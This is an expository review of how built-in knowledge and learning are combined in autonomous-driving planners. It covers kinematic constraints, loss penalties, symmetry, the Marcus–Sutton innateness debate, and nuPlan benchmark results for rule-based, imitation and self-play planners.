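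These claims all come from the developers, and Computer Weekly reports no test results. The evidence would be deterministic, meaning that the same facts and rules always produce the same conclusion. But if the perception system records a red light as green, the software will produce a logically valid proof that the car was allowed to drive on. The record could also show that a learned planner's decision was legal without showing why the planner made it. It would still be useful for finding violations across millions of simulated miles, which people could not do by hand.

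### Hybrid AI as a means of human control

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), from Utrecht University and the Dutch research organisation TNO, argue in *Addressing Ethical Challenges in Automated Vehicles* that automated cars need explicit rules so that society can decide how they behave. Human control usually means a driver who can take over, but a fully automated car has no driver. They therefore want a "human before the loop", who sets the car's goals before it drives.

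This requires goals that people can read and change. In a network trained end to end, the balance between a passenger's time and a cyclist's safety is spread over millions of weights, and nobody chose it explicitly. Gros and colleagues propose a hybrid system in which neural networks handle perception and prediction, and a symbolic layer makes decisions using an explicit ethical goal function. This function scores possible outcomes by the harm they involve, moral as well as physical. Developers would be responsible for how well the car meets its goals, and regulators could oversee the goals.

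The strongest part of this argument is the division of responsibility, because a regulator can debate whether a car should give cyclists 1.5 metres or 2 but cannot debate a weight matrix. The case against deep learning is less convincing. Gros and colleagues use Wayve's GAIA-1 as their example of a car that drives by deep learning alone, but GAIA-1 generates video of driving scenes. They also treat poor adaptation to new situations as inherent in deep learning, which is a question for experiments. To support the symbolic side, they cite a planner that used a knowledge graph to judge risks. It performed well in 309 simulated variations of four situations, but the test did not include an ethical goal function.

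They acknowledge that symbolic systems also have problems. Experts have to write and maintain the rules, which is slow and error-prone, and the computation required can grow very quickly as rules are added. A goal function also weighs harms against each other, so it expresses a preference among them but does not guarantee that any particular harm will be avoided.

The German research centre DFKI and the consultancy Accenture argue for what they call neuro-explicit AI, a form of hybrid AI that includes domain knowledge and physical laws. DFKI's *Responsible AI in the Automotive Industry* (2024), a press release for their joint white paper, says that current deep learning is not trustworthy enough for highly critical uses such as automated driving. It reports that combining reinforcement learning with planning during the drive can improve safety, for instance in avoiding pedestrians, but gives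 no figures.

Both proposals depend on the link between the networks and the rules. If regulators decide that cars may pass a red light to make way for an ambulance, engineers can change one line of the symbolic layer. But if a car's network has learned to classify pedestrians as red lights, the new rule would also permit the car to drive at people, and nobody could detect this by reading the rules.

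## Ways of building knowledge into a driving network

Besides traffic rules, designers know that a car cannot slide sideways into a parking space, and that a junction works the same way whether the car enters it from the south or the west. A network that isn't given this knowledge has to infer it from recordings, which contain the least about the situations where mistakes are worst. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022), a survey from a German research project, points out that nobody can expect to find real recordings in which the recording car is about to hit someone.

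Wörmann and colleagues group the methods by technique, such as extra loss terms, data augmentation, attention, maps and state-space models (equations for how a system changes from one moment to the next). For a safety guarantee, it matters more where in the system the knowledge enters, because this determines what still holds after training:

| Place | Example | What holds whatever the weights are |
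|---|---|---|
| Training data and simulator | scenes in which the car starts off course | nothing |
| Representation | road users as boxes on a map | the network cannot react to what the format omits |
| Architecture | turning the scene turns the trajectory | the symmetry |
| Loss | a penalty for overlapping another vehicle | nothing |
| Output | a fixed model of the car converts steering into a path | the limits in that model |

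### Training data and representation

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an early Waymo planner that uses knowledge in several of these places. Its network receives a drawing of the scene from above rather than camera images. A separate perception system produces the drawing at 20 centimetres per pixel, with lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, the planned route and a box for each road user. The network therefore doesn't have to learn from raw pixels that a van is one solid object. Engineers can also create new training scenes by moving a box, which is much easier than producing a convincing camera image.

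However, the planner cannot use anything the drawing leaves out, such as a driver's hand signal. The drawing also reached only 64 metres ahead, which limited the planner's ability to merge at T-junctions.

After training by pure imitation on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of driving, the car could still get stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it. Bansal and colleagues therefore altered some recordings. They moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. This adds to the data the simple knowledge that a car that has drifted should return to its lane.

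In 20 simulated variations, the car then started off-centre before a bend. The pure imitator never recovered. A network trained with the altered recordings recovered in half of the variations, and versions that also had penalties for bad driving and gave imitation less weight recovered in all of them. On ordinary recordings, however, the pure imitator predicted the human's path more accurately than the final planner. The causal confusion results showed the same mismatch between prediction accuracy and driving performance.

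### A limit on turning that holds for any weights

Many planners output future positions directly, and nothing prevents such a network from proposing a position that the car cannot reach. Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap*, have the network output pedal and steering commands instead. A fixed formula, the kinematic bicycle model, then turns these commands into a path. It treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. Four numbers describe the car: its position (x, y), its heading θ and its speed v. In a simple version of the model, they change at these rates:

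dx/dt = v·cos(θ)

dy/dt = v·sin(θ)

dθ/dt = v·tan(δ)/L

dv/dt = a

Here a is the acceleration, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. The network's raw steering output σ can be any number, so the designers set δ = 0.6·tanh(σ) radians. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the steering angle cannot exceed 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees. With L = 2.9 metres, the heading can change by at most tan(0.6)/2.9 ≈ 0.236 radians per metre travelled, so no path can turn more tightly than a circle of radius 1/0.236 ≈ 4.2 metres.

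This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds whether or not the network is trained. A software update doesn't invalidate it as long as the formula stays the same. The formula is also differentiable, so training can compare the resulting path with the human's and pass the error back to the commands.

*Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (Cui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), a study from Uber's self-driving unit, measured the effect of such a layer. The layer limited steering to 45 degrees and acceleration to 8 m/s². The networks predicted the paths of other vehicles rather than planning the car's own, and the data came from 240 hours of driving.

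| Prediction method | Position error after 6 s | Heading error after 6 s | Infeasible paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network outputs positions | 4.25 m | 7.69° | 26.0% |
| Recurrent network outputs positions | 4.25 m | 7.20° | 22.9% |
| Network outputs a constant velocity | 5.79 m | 8.00° | 0% |
| Network with bicycle model | 4.21 m | 4.92° | 0% |

A path counted as infeasible if it turned more tightly than the vehicle could. Many of the infeasible paths belonged to slow or stopping vehicles, whose heading is hard to calculate from closely spaced points, so the 26% is not the share of predictions that swerved wildly. The bicycle model reduced the heading error by over a third but hardly changed the position error. The recurrent network could in theory have learned the same formula from the data, but nearly a quarter of its paths were infeasible.

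The zeros in the last column follow from the design and are not evidence of good prediction. A straight line at constant speed is also always feasible, but it had the largest position error in the table.

If a planner proposes an infeasible path and a checker approves it, the car cannot follow that path and will go somewhere the checker has not tested. In *PlanRL* (2026), removing a feasibility check from a planner trained by reinforcement learning lowered its success rate and driving score on all the benchmarks tested. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues report that their method raised one simulated driving score by up to 61.1%. But they also changed the training to compare positions instead of commands, so the turning limit may explain little of that gain.

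### What the turning limit leaves open

A path straight into a wall can satisfy every equation in the bicycle model, because the model does not include the car's surroundings. *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022) notes that methods with a built-in planner can include constraints from the surroundings, which a bicycle-model layer cannot, but may lose some of the detail of short-term human behaviour. These constraints, like the checkers described earlier, depend on perception.

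The model even permits some turns that no car can make. Driving round a circle of radius R at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R. For a radius of 4.2 metres, this is about 24 m/s² at 10 m/s, more than twice what tyres can provide on a dry road, and about 6 m/s² at 5 m/s, which they can provide. This is consistent with *Case Study* (2019), which verifies a neural controller for an autonomous racing car and uses a kinematic bicycle model because that model tracks the car reasonably well below 5 m/s.

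The steering can also swing from full left to full right between one step and the next, half a second later. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues offer a second formula that limits how quickly the curvature changes. Each such addition extends the guarantee to more of the car's real behaviour, but none accounts for the wall.

### Penalties for collisions and leaving the road

ChauffeurNet's designers dealt with obstacles through the loss. For each future moment, the network estimates the probability B(x, y) that the car will cover each pixel of the drawing. The collision penalty is

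(1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

where W and H are the width and height of the drawing in pixels, and Obj is 1 at pixels that another road user occupies and 0 elsewhere. For the off-road penalty, the designers replaced Obj with 1 − Road, where Road is 1 on the road and 0 off it. Both penalties shrink as the predicted overlap shrinks, so training can use them to move the path.

The collision penalty has almost no effect on ordinary recordings, because the human drivers did not crash and a network that imitates them well is hardly ever penalised. In some of the altered recordings, the car hits another vehicle or leaves the road, so the penalties apply more often. Bansal and colleagues also switched off the imitation terms for a random half of the examples, so that the penalties were the main influence on what the network learned from them.

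In tests on 20 variations of a street with a parked car, the full version of the planner hit the car in 10% of them, and each of the simpler versions did so in about half. Some variations began at such a high speed that even a perfect driver might have crashed, so the 10% is not a general collision rate. The penalties clearly helped, but they are a soft constraint, and the trained network could still plan a path through the parked car.

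The formula also penalises collisions by the number of overlapping pixels, and a pedestrian drawn as a half-metre square covers only about six. Running over the pedestrian would therefore add less to the loss than scraping along the side of a parked van, unless the designers gave pedestrians extra weight.

The same fact about how a car turns can be used as a hard or a soft constraint. *FeaXDrive* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a soft one, penalising paths during training if their curvature exceeds the smaller of 0.166 and 6/v² per metre, where v is the speed in m/s. The first number comes from the six-metre turning radius of the minivan that recorded the data. The second limits sideways acceleration to 6 m/s², so at 10 m/s the penalty applies to turns with a radius below about 17 metres. This is more realistic than a fixed steering limit, but the penalty only discourages violations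 and does not rule them out.

Their planner refines random noise into a path, as Alpamayo's action expert does. The table shows the planner at successive stages of training on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The last two rows are alternative versions of the final stage.

| Stage | Too sharply curved | Off the drivable area | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 7.51% | 5.42% | 86.56 |
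| + curvature penalty | 0.13% | 5.06% | 86.57 |
| + map guidance | 0.88% | 2.54% | 88.75 |
| + reinforcement learning for the score | 5.79% | 1.72% | 90.56 |
| + the same with a reward for feasible curves | 2.40% | 1.69% | 90.00 |

The penalty removed nearly all the infeasible curves, leaving a rate of 0.13%, without lowering the score. Later training stages with other aims brought many of them back. Reinforcement learning for the score alone raised the rate to 5.79%, and in another planner that Wang and colleagues reproduced, such training raised it from 8.05% to 15.5%. A safety case that cited the 0.13% rate would have been out of date after the next training stage.

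Engineers could avoid this by building the speed-dependent limit into the output layer. The bicycle model already contains the speed, so they would only have to cap tan(δ) at 6L/v². At 10 m/s, the wheels could then turn by at most 10 degrees instead of 34, and later training could not change the limit.

Map guidance adjusts the path while the planner refines it. At each step, a program calculates how far the car's corners would be from the edge of the drivable area and nudges the path inwards if they are too close. This halved the share of paths that left the drivable area, but one in forty still did.

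### Symmetry

If somebody turned a whole traffic scene by 90 degrees, the right trajectory would turn with it. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. For a planner f, a scene s and any combination T of shifting and turning, it requires

f(T·s) = T·f(s)

A network with this property that has learned to give way at a junction from the south doesn't have to learn it again from the west. Designers can guarantee it by using only layers that have the property themselves. With two such layers f₁ and f₂,

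f₂(f₁(T·s)) = f₂(T·f₁(s)) = T·f₂(f₁(s))

and the same reasoning extends to any number of layers.

If a planner only has to move its own car, it is easier to describe everything relative to the car's position and heading. Rotating the whole scene then leaves the input unchanged. The problem is harder when one network has to predict many road users together, because each has its own position and heading. A common solution is to calculate the relative position of every pair, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of road users.

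*Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with DriveGATr, a network that simulates traffic. DriveGATr represents positions and headings as groups of eight numbers and combines them only through operations proven to be equivariant, meaning that rotating or shifting the input rotates or shifts the output in the same way. When the researchers rotated a scene by 90 degrees and moved it 100 metres, DriveGATr produced the same traffic in the new place. A plain transformer produced clearly different traffic, although its training included randomly rotated and shifted scenes.

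DriveGATr scored 0.7620 for realism, where higher is better, and the plain transformer scored 0.7257. Symmetry alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a third network that was also fully symmetric scored only 0.7251. That network used pairwise positions, and to fit into memory it was limited to eight neighbours and four pieces of the map for each road user.

Built-in symmetry also reduces the data needed. Xu, Chen and colleagues trained their networks on 1% to 100% of the dataset and found that the networks with more built-in structure tended to learn more from the same number of scenes. They acknowledge that this advantage shrinks as training grows, but only at a scale far beyond today's public driving datasets. Adding rotated copies of the training scenes can have a similar effect. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), an ordinary transformer trained for thousands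 of passes over such copies needed no more data than a symmetric one.

A symmetry built into the layers holds for every input, including those from unfamiliar places. According to *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), a symmetry learned from altered copies is not guaranteed to hold far from the training data. In the image networks tested there, the deviation from symmetry was larger on new images than on training images, and larger still on unusual ones.

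A proof of symmetry shows that a planner behaves consistently. If engineers show that a symmetric planner stops for a pedestrian in one scene, it also stops in every shifted or turned copy of that scene, which saves a lot of testing. But if it hits the pedestrian in one scene, it does so in every copy. The proof also starts from a list of objects, so it doesn't cover perception failures, such as low sun blinding the camera only when the car faces west.

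Sevincel (2026), in *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner*, shows that symmetry can be a poor indicator of safety. In the experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a three-dimensional space with 40 obstacles. One trained planner deviated from perfect symmetry by less than 2%, yet 48.9% of its paths in new environments hit something.

That planner was still much better than its predecessor. With problems given in ordinary coordinates, only 14.6% of paths were free of collisions, compared with 15.6% for a straight line from start to goal. Coordinates aligned with the start and goal raised this to 51.1%. Enforcing the one remaining symmetry added less than a percentage point. Giving the planner the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle raised the figure to 79.4%. RRT-Connect, a conventional search algorithm that checks the obstacles directly, solved 99.6% of the same problems.

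Designers also have to choose the right symmetry. The design DriveGATr is based on treats mirror images as equivalent. Xu, Chen and colleagues had to change this because traffic keeps to one side of the road. If a car is in the middle of an empty, unmarked street that looks the same on both sides, the scene is its own mirror image. A mirror-symmetric planner with a single output would then have to drive straight down the middle, no matter how many examples of keeping right it was trained on.

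### When the built-in knowledge is wrong

Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) write in *From Machine Learning to Robotics* that designers who build in strong assumptions help a robot learn quickly and reliably from little data, but limit it to the conditions in which those assumptions hold. Roy and colleagues consider a system truly autonomous only if it can run long enough for almost every prior assumption to fail.

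The bicycle model assumes that the wheels do not slip. On ice, tyres may provide a sideways acceleration of only about 1 m/s². At 5 m/s the tightest turn then has a radius of 25 metres, but the output layer still permits a radius of 4.2 metres. The planner would produce a path that is feasible under the model, and the car would slide off it. A more detailed model can include tyre forces, but it needs an estimate of how slippery the road is. If a network makes this estimate from camera images, the guarantee again depends on the network.

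A false hard constraint is also more difficult to correct than a false penalty. Enough contrary examples in training can outweigh a penalty, but they cannot change a fixed formula. For example, an articulated bus bends in the middle, so a single bicycle model cannot describe how its rear half moves, even if the training data contain thousands of such buses.

Maps go out of date. If roadworks shift a lane three metres to the left, guidance like that in FeaXDrive would push the path back towards the old lane, where the barriers now stand. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that a planner may depend on a map in this way even if it never receives one as an input.

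One study examined networks that drive in the simulator CARLA and receive target points marking the route. The points come from a map, lie in the centre of the lane and are about 30 metres apart. In towns absent from the training data, the planner TransFuser completed 84% of its route on average with target points, but only 56% with commands such as "turn right". It never strayed far from the route with target points, but did so about once per kilometre with commands.

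The improvement came from a shortcut the networks had learned rather than from better driving. When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, the planned path led towards the nearest target point. If that point was close, the car returned to the lane centre, which cleared its accumulated errors. If the point lay beyond a bend, the path could cut the corner and take the car into the oncoming lane. A misplaced point would presumably lead the car off course in the same way.

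Part of the cause was a layer that averaged the sensor features over the whole scene, which lost the information about where things were. Replacing it with a layer that kept the locations raised route completion to 93% and cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre.

The output format also affected how cautiously the network drove. The expert in the training data drove at one of four speeds (29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h). TransFuser had to output a single set of future positions, so when it was uncertain whether to continue or stop, its output implied a speed in between. This unintended caution prevented collisions. When Jaeger and colleagues instead had the network output a path and choose the most likely of the four speeds, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70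 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the four speeds, weighted by the probability the network gave to each, lowered the rate to 0.83.

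## Whether driving knowledge should be built in or learned

Engineers have to choose every fact they build into a driving network, write it down and keep it correct. Some researchers would therefore let the network learn almost everything from data. Others expect a network without built-in knowledge to keep failing in situations missing from its training data. The dispute is much older than learned driving, and part of it concerns what infants know before they have had time to learn.

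### What infants seem to start with

The psychologists Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue in *Core knowledge* that humans have four core systems, for representing objects, agents, number and space, and possibly a fifth for social partners. Spelke later counts at least six in *Precis of What Babies Know*. The object system has three principles: objects move as connected wholes (cohesion), follow unbroken paths (continuity), and do not affect each other at a distance (contact). Infants expect agents' actions to serve a goal and to reach it efficiently.

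Infants a few months old could have learned some of these abilities by watching. Newborns and newly hatched chicks provide the best evidence against this, because they show some of the abilities without any visual experience. Scientific American calls the theory bold but still controversial.

A driver relies on similar expectations, such as that a cyclist who passes behind a van still exists and that a pedestrian walking towards a crossing probably wants to cross. But the human systems are a poor blueprint for a car. Infants can represent only about three objects at a time, and they have no comparable system for sand or liquids. Spelke and Kinzler add that core knowledge leads adults into errors where its principles do not hold.

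### Marcus's case for innate knowledge

*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) describes cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of innate algorithms, innate representational formats, innate knowledge and experience. A blank slate would have a minimal a and no r or k. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed ten things that AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, causality, and a capacity to represent paths, obstacles and individuals that persist over time. LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate.

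AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, was the strongest evidence for LeCun's side. DeepMind had described its immediate predecessor as starting from a blank slate. Marcus points out that the programmers had supplied the rules, the structure of the board and a method for searching possible moves. He admits that his positive argument for innate knowledge is weaker, because nobody has systematically tested which innate knowledge helps across many tasks.

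One of his arguments is that a baby ibex on a cliff is better off born with some climbing skill, because a fall could kill it before it learns. The comparison suits a car on a public road, but a car in a simulator can crash repeatedly without harming anyone.

His other argument concerns rare events. In the Carnegie Council interview *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he distinguishes interpolation, or handling cases close to known examples, from extrapolation to cases far from them. Neural networks are good at interpolation and poor at extrapolation, and driving requires both. Keeping to a lane is easy to learn from data, he says, but judging when to change lanes is much harder. Marcus's *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* quotes a 2016 interview in which he gives the example of a parade. A person who has seen few parades can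 still work out that many people are about and that it is best to wait.

Object permanence would not be enough to make a car wait for a parade. The knowledge Marcus wants therefore goes well beyond constraints such as a turning limit, and nobody has written most of it down as formulas.

### How a known starting point would help a guarantee

*Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus's reply to LeCun, connects the search for an innate basis with AI that is "safe, trustworthy and interpretable". Continuity, the principle that objects do not vanish or jump from place to place, shows how this connection could work for a car. The system that tracks road users could have continuity as a hard constraint, along with a top speed of 8 m/s for cyclists. If a cyclist disappeared behind a van for 1.5 seconds, the tracker would then have to treat every place the cyclist could have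 reached within 12 metres as possibly occupied. An engineer could predict this for a street that nobody has recorded, or for a lorry or a hedge instead of a van. The prediction assumes that the sensors saw the cyclist beforehand and that the top speed is right.

A network that learned object permanence from recordings might, on average, track hidden cyclists as well as a system with that knowledge built in. But the engineer would have to test it with vans, lorries and hedges, and could not be sure it would work with kinds of obstacle that had not been tested.

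The guarantee comes from fixing the constraint, whether it was built in or learned. Built-in knowledge can still change with experience, as Marcus himself expects of an animal's inborn skills. If designers put knowledge only into a network's starting weights, training can overwrite it. A rule that a program learned from examples can support a guarantee once engineers have checked it and fixed it in place.

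### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known case against building knowledge in is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019). The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. In Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods that used more computation and more learning also overtook methods built on human knowledge. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but later holds progress back. He says designers should leave the system to discover space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, a list close to Spelke's core systems.

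The history Sutton describes is a strong reason to expect learned planners to improve faster than hand-written ones, but a weaker argument against all built-in structure. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same filter at every position in an image. Convolution is also Marcus's favourite example of useful innate structure, so the two disagree about how much to build in rather than whether to build in anything.

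Sutton's essay is also about performance rather than guarantees. The best speech recogniser can still mishear a word occasionally, and nobody asks for proof that it will never mishear a particular one. Sutton agrees that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, which matters more to a manufacturer than to a research field because a manufacturer has to justify the car it sells this year.

### A network that learned some physics from video

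In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge of objects has to be innate. Their network, V-JEPA, learns from video without being given object labels or laws of physics. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers called representations. During training, a program hides parts of each video, and a predictor predicts the representation of the hidden parts from the rest.

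The test borrows a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. The researchers used pairs of videos that differ in one event. For instance, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but comes out again in only one. V-JEPA predicts the representation of the coming frames, and the researchers measure how far the prediction is from the representation of the actual frames. They count a pair as correct if this error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

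V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels and two large multimodal language models did only slightly better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys.

The averages hide large differences between properties. The next table compares five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks:

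| Property | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects continue to exist when hidden | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects continue to exist when hidden | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Objects continue to exist when hidden | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Objects keep moving by inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Objects cannot pass through each other | GRASP, InfLevel | no significant gain | – |
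| Objects collide realistically | GRASP | no significant gain | – |

These results are good evidence that a system can learn object permanence without anyone building it in. Predicting representations worked much better than predicting pixels, so Marcus could reply that the design still mattered. But choosing what to predict is a choice of learning method, which Sutton's position allows, and doesn't build in knowledge about objects.

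V-JEPA's failures involve solid objects and collisions, which a car most needs to represent. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos. V-JEPA also processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, and its predictions don't account for the car's own actions, so it cannot compare what would happen if the car braked or didn't.

The test is also easier than the task on the road. V-JEPA's score depends only on which of two nearly identical videos gives the larger error, while a car has one view of the street and no impossible version to compare it with. The researchers also chose the length of preceding video that gave the best result for each property. Even with these advantages, the smaller network got more than a quarter of the InfLevel pairs on hidden objects wrong. Later models may do better, but a higher success rate on test videos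 would still not set a limit on where a hidden cyclist can be.

### Rules against imitation

Driving research has its own version of the contest. The simulator nuPlan recreates 15-second scenes from 1,300 hours of real driving and scores planners from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort and safety. Causing a crash usually reduces the score for the scene to zero. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, chose 1,118 of these scenes as a benchmark called Val14, and compared learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old:

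dv/dt = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the desired gap, a the maximum acceleration and δ a constant. On an open road the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to half of s*, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes at 3a or more.

This formula scored 77 when other vehicles reacted to the car. The best learned planner scored 72, and two others scored 50 and 55. Dauner and colleagues then built PDM-Closed, which scored 92. It applies the formula at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, simulates the 15 resulting trajectories and picks the best. It also brakes hard if it predicts a collision within two seconds.

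PDM-Closed could not change lanes, but it had advantages that a real car lacks. It received the exact positions of all objects and a perfect map, and its scoring closely resembled the benchmark's own. That resemblance probably explains only part of the result. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports 90.0 for a textbook planner with its own scoring, on the version of Val14 in which other traffic replays its recorded motion. PDM-Closed scores 2.8 points higher there.

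*Dash2Sim* (2026) found that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed also beat purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points in reconstructed work zones where other traffic did not react, although it drove very conservatively. A hybrid of a learned planner and a rule-based safety mechanism did best. But the learned planners in these comparisons mostly imitated recorded driving, so the results are stronger evidence against imitation than against learning in general.

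### Self-play catches up

In self-play, copies of one network drive many vehicles in a simulator and learn by reinforcement from their interactions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used this method in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) to train a system called GigaFlow, which drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days without human driving data. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the trained system averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. For human drivers, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives about 800,000 kilometres per police-reported crash in the United States, and as little as 24,800 kilometres per crash in San Francisco. The comparison favours GigaFlow because its simulated traffic consisted of drivers like itself.

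By July 2026, a self-play planner had outperformed PDM-Closed on both routine and unusual scenes. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained this planner without any recorded driving. The table also includes scores for *Mosaic*, which chooses between a rule-based planner and a largely learned one. InterPlan consists of 80 nuPlan scenes altered to include roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and similar problems.

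| Planner | Source of its behaviour | Val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | rules | 77.3 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM, 60 candidate trajectories | rules | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 82.7 | 25.8 |
| FlowDrive | imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| Mosaic | rules and learning | 94.18 | 54.1 |
| GigaFlow | self-play | 93.8 | – |
| TerraZero | self-play | 94.19 | 70.9 |

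TerraZero and Mosaic are level on Val14, but TerraZero scores far higher on InterPlan. SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed, comes closest to TerraZero on InterPlan. With 15 candidates instead of 60, SPDM does slightly better on Val14, but its InterPlan score falls to 42.

High scores on these benchmarks are weaker evidence that a planner can handle unfamiliar situations than they appear. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, argue that following the lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to solve Val14. The surrounding traffic in both benchmarks follows the Intelligent Driver Model, so it is predictable and cooperative. TerraZero's training included drivers using the same model, as well as roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that InterPlan's scenes resemble ones their planner has practised. The result shows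 that designers can train a planner for rare events they have thought of, which is useful, but Marcus's argument concerns events they have not thought of.

Distelzweig and colleagues found that ordinary self-play generalises badly to other drivers. Their planner almost never caused a collision among copies of itself. Among vehicles using the Intelligent Driver Model, its collision rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve over 100 billion training steps. They say GigaFlow reduced this problem by giving each simulated driver different priorities, but needed an enormous amount of training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports that an attempt to reproduce GigaFlow's approach did not match its performance. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play can also produce driving that humans find hard to predict and coordinate with.

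Self-play without human driving data can still rely on human knowledge. TerraZero's designers gave it real street maps, lists of objects instead of camera images, physical models of each type of vehicle, and penalties for breaking traffic rules. They also used PDM-Closed to drive some of the other cars. Marcus made the same point about AlphaZero. Sutton's supporters can answer that nobody told TerraZero how to overtake or pass roadworks, and that it did both better than planners with hand-written manoeuvres. The lists of objects may also become unnecessary, since *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the method to camera images.

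### Waymo's position and Marcus's forecasts

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, uses both learned and built-in knowledge. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes how the company replaced many specialised modules with a few large models. It says this lets data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. But it also calls detailed maps a powerful "prior", a source of information that helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads.

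The two statements are compatible. The priors Waymo rejects are engineers' guesses about which features of a scene matter, while a map records facts about particular streets, which the company can check and update. Waymo says its cars treat the map as one more input alongside the sensors, so a car can in principle respond to a detour the map does not show. The company also builds in knowledge of physical limits and traffic law, using a separate layer that checks each trajectory against them.

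Waymo's mileage is also the best available test of Marcus's forecasts. In 2016 he said that driverless cars were fine in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain and anything unfamiliar. In August 2023, days after California allowed Waymo and its competitor Cruise to operate around the clock throughout San Francisco, Marcus wrote that nobody knew how to build a car that could handle the endless variety of edge cases, and that it was "insane" to expand everywhere without a solution. He pointed to a driverless car that had just got stuck in concrete and to ten that had stalled in a busy street. The ten had lost contact with their control centre, which is a different problem from handling unfamiliar scenes.

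Three years later, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Marcus was wrong if he meant that edge cases would have to be solved before a large driverless service could work. In the 2021 interview, though, he expected driverless cars to save many lives eventually. Waymo's record doesn't test his narrower claim that learning from data is not enough by itself, because Waymo also uses maps, lidar, radar and a separate check. Waymo agrees with him that nobody can find every edge case on the road, and generates rare events in simulation instead.

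### Driving better and knowing what to rely on

The dispute often merges the question of which method drives better with the question of which gives engineers knowledge they can inspect and rely on. On driving performance, the trend favours learning. Rules beat imitation in 2023, but self-play has since overtaken the rules on nuPlan's benchmarks, and Sutton's history suggests that the lead will grow. Physical knowledge that a network learned from video or simulation may well be enough for excellent driving.

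The second question is still open, and a high score does not settle it. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, TerraZero scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, so it caused a collision in roughly one scene in twenty. Its designers can examine those scenes afterwards, but they cannot tell from the weights which other scenes would also lead to a collision.

PDM-Closed is easier to inspect than the learned planner, but that does not make it reliable. Its forecast assumes that every other road user will keep the same velocity. An engineer can read that assumption, see that it fails whenever somebody brakes or turns, and list the situations in which the planner is unreliable. The learned planner may anticipate braking better, but nobody can write such a list for it.

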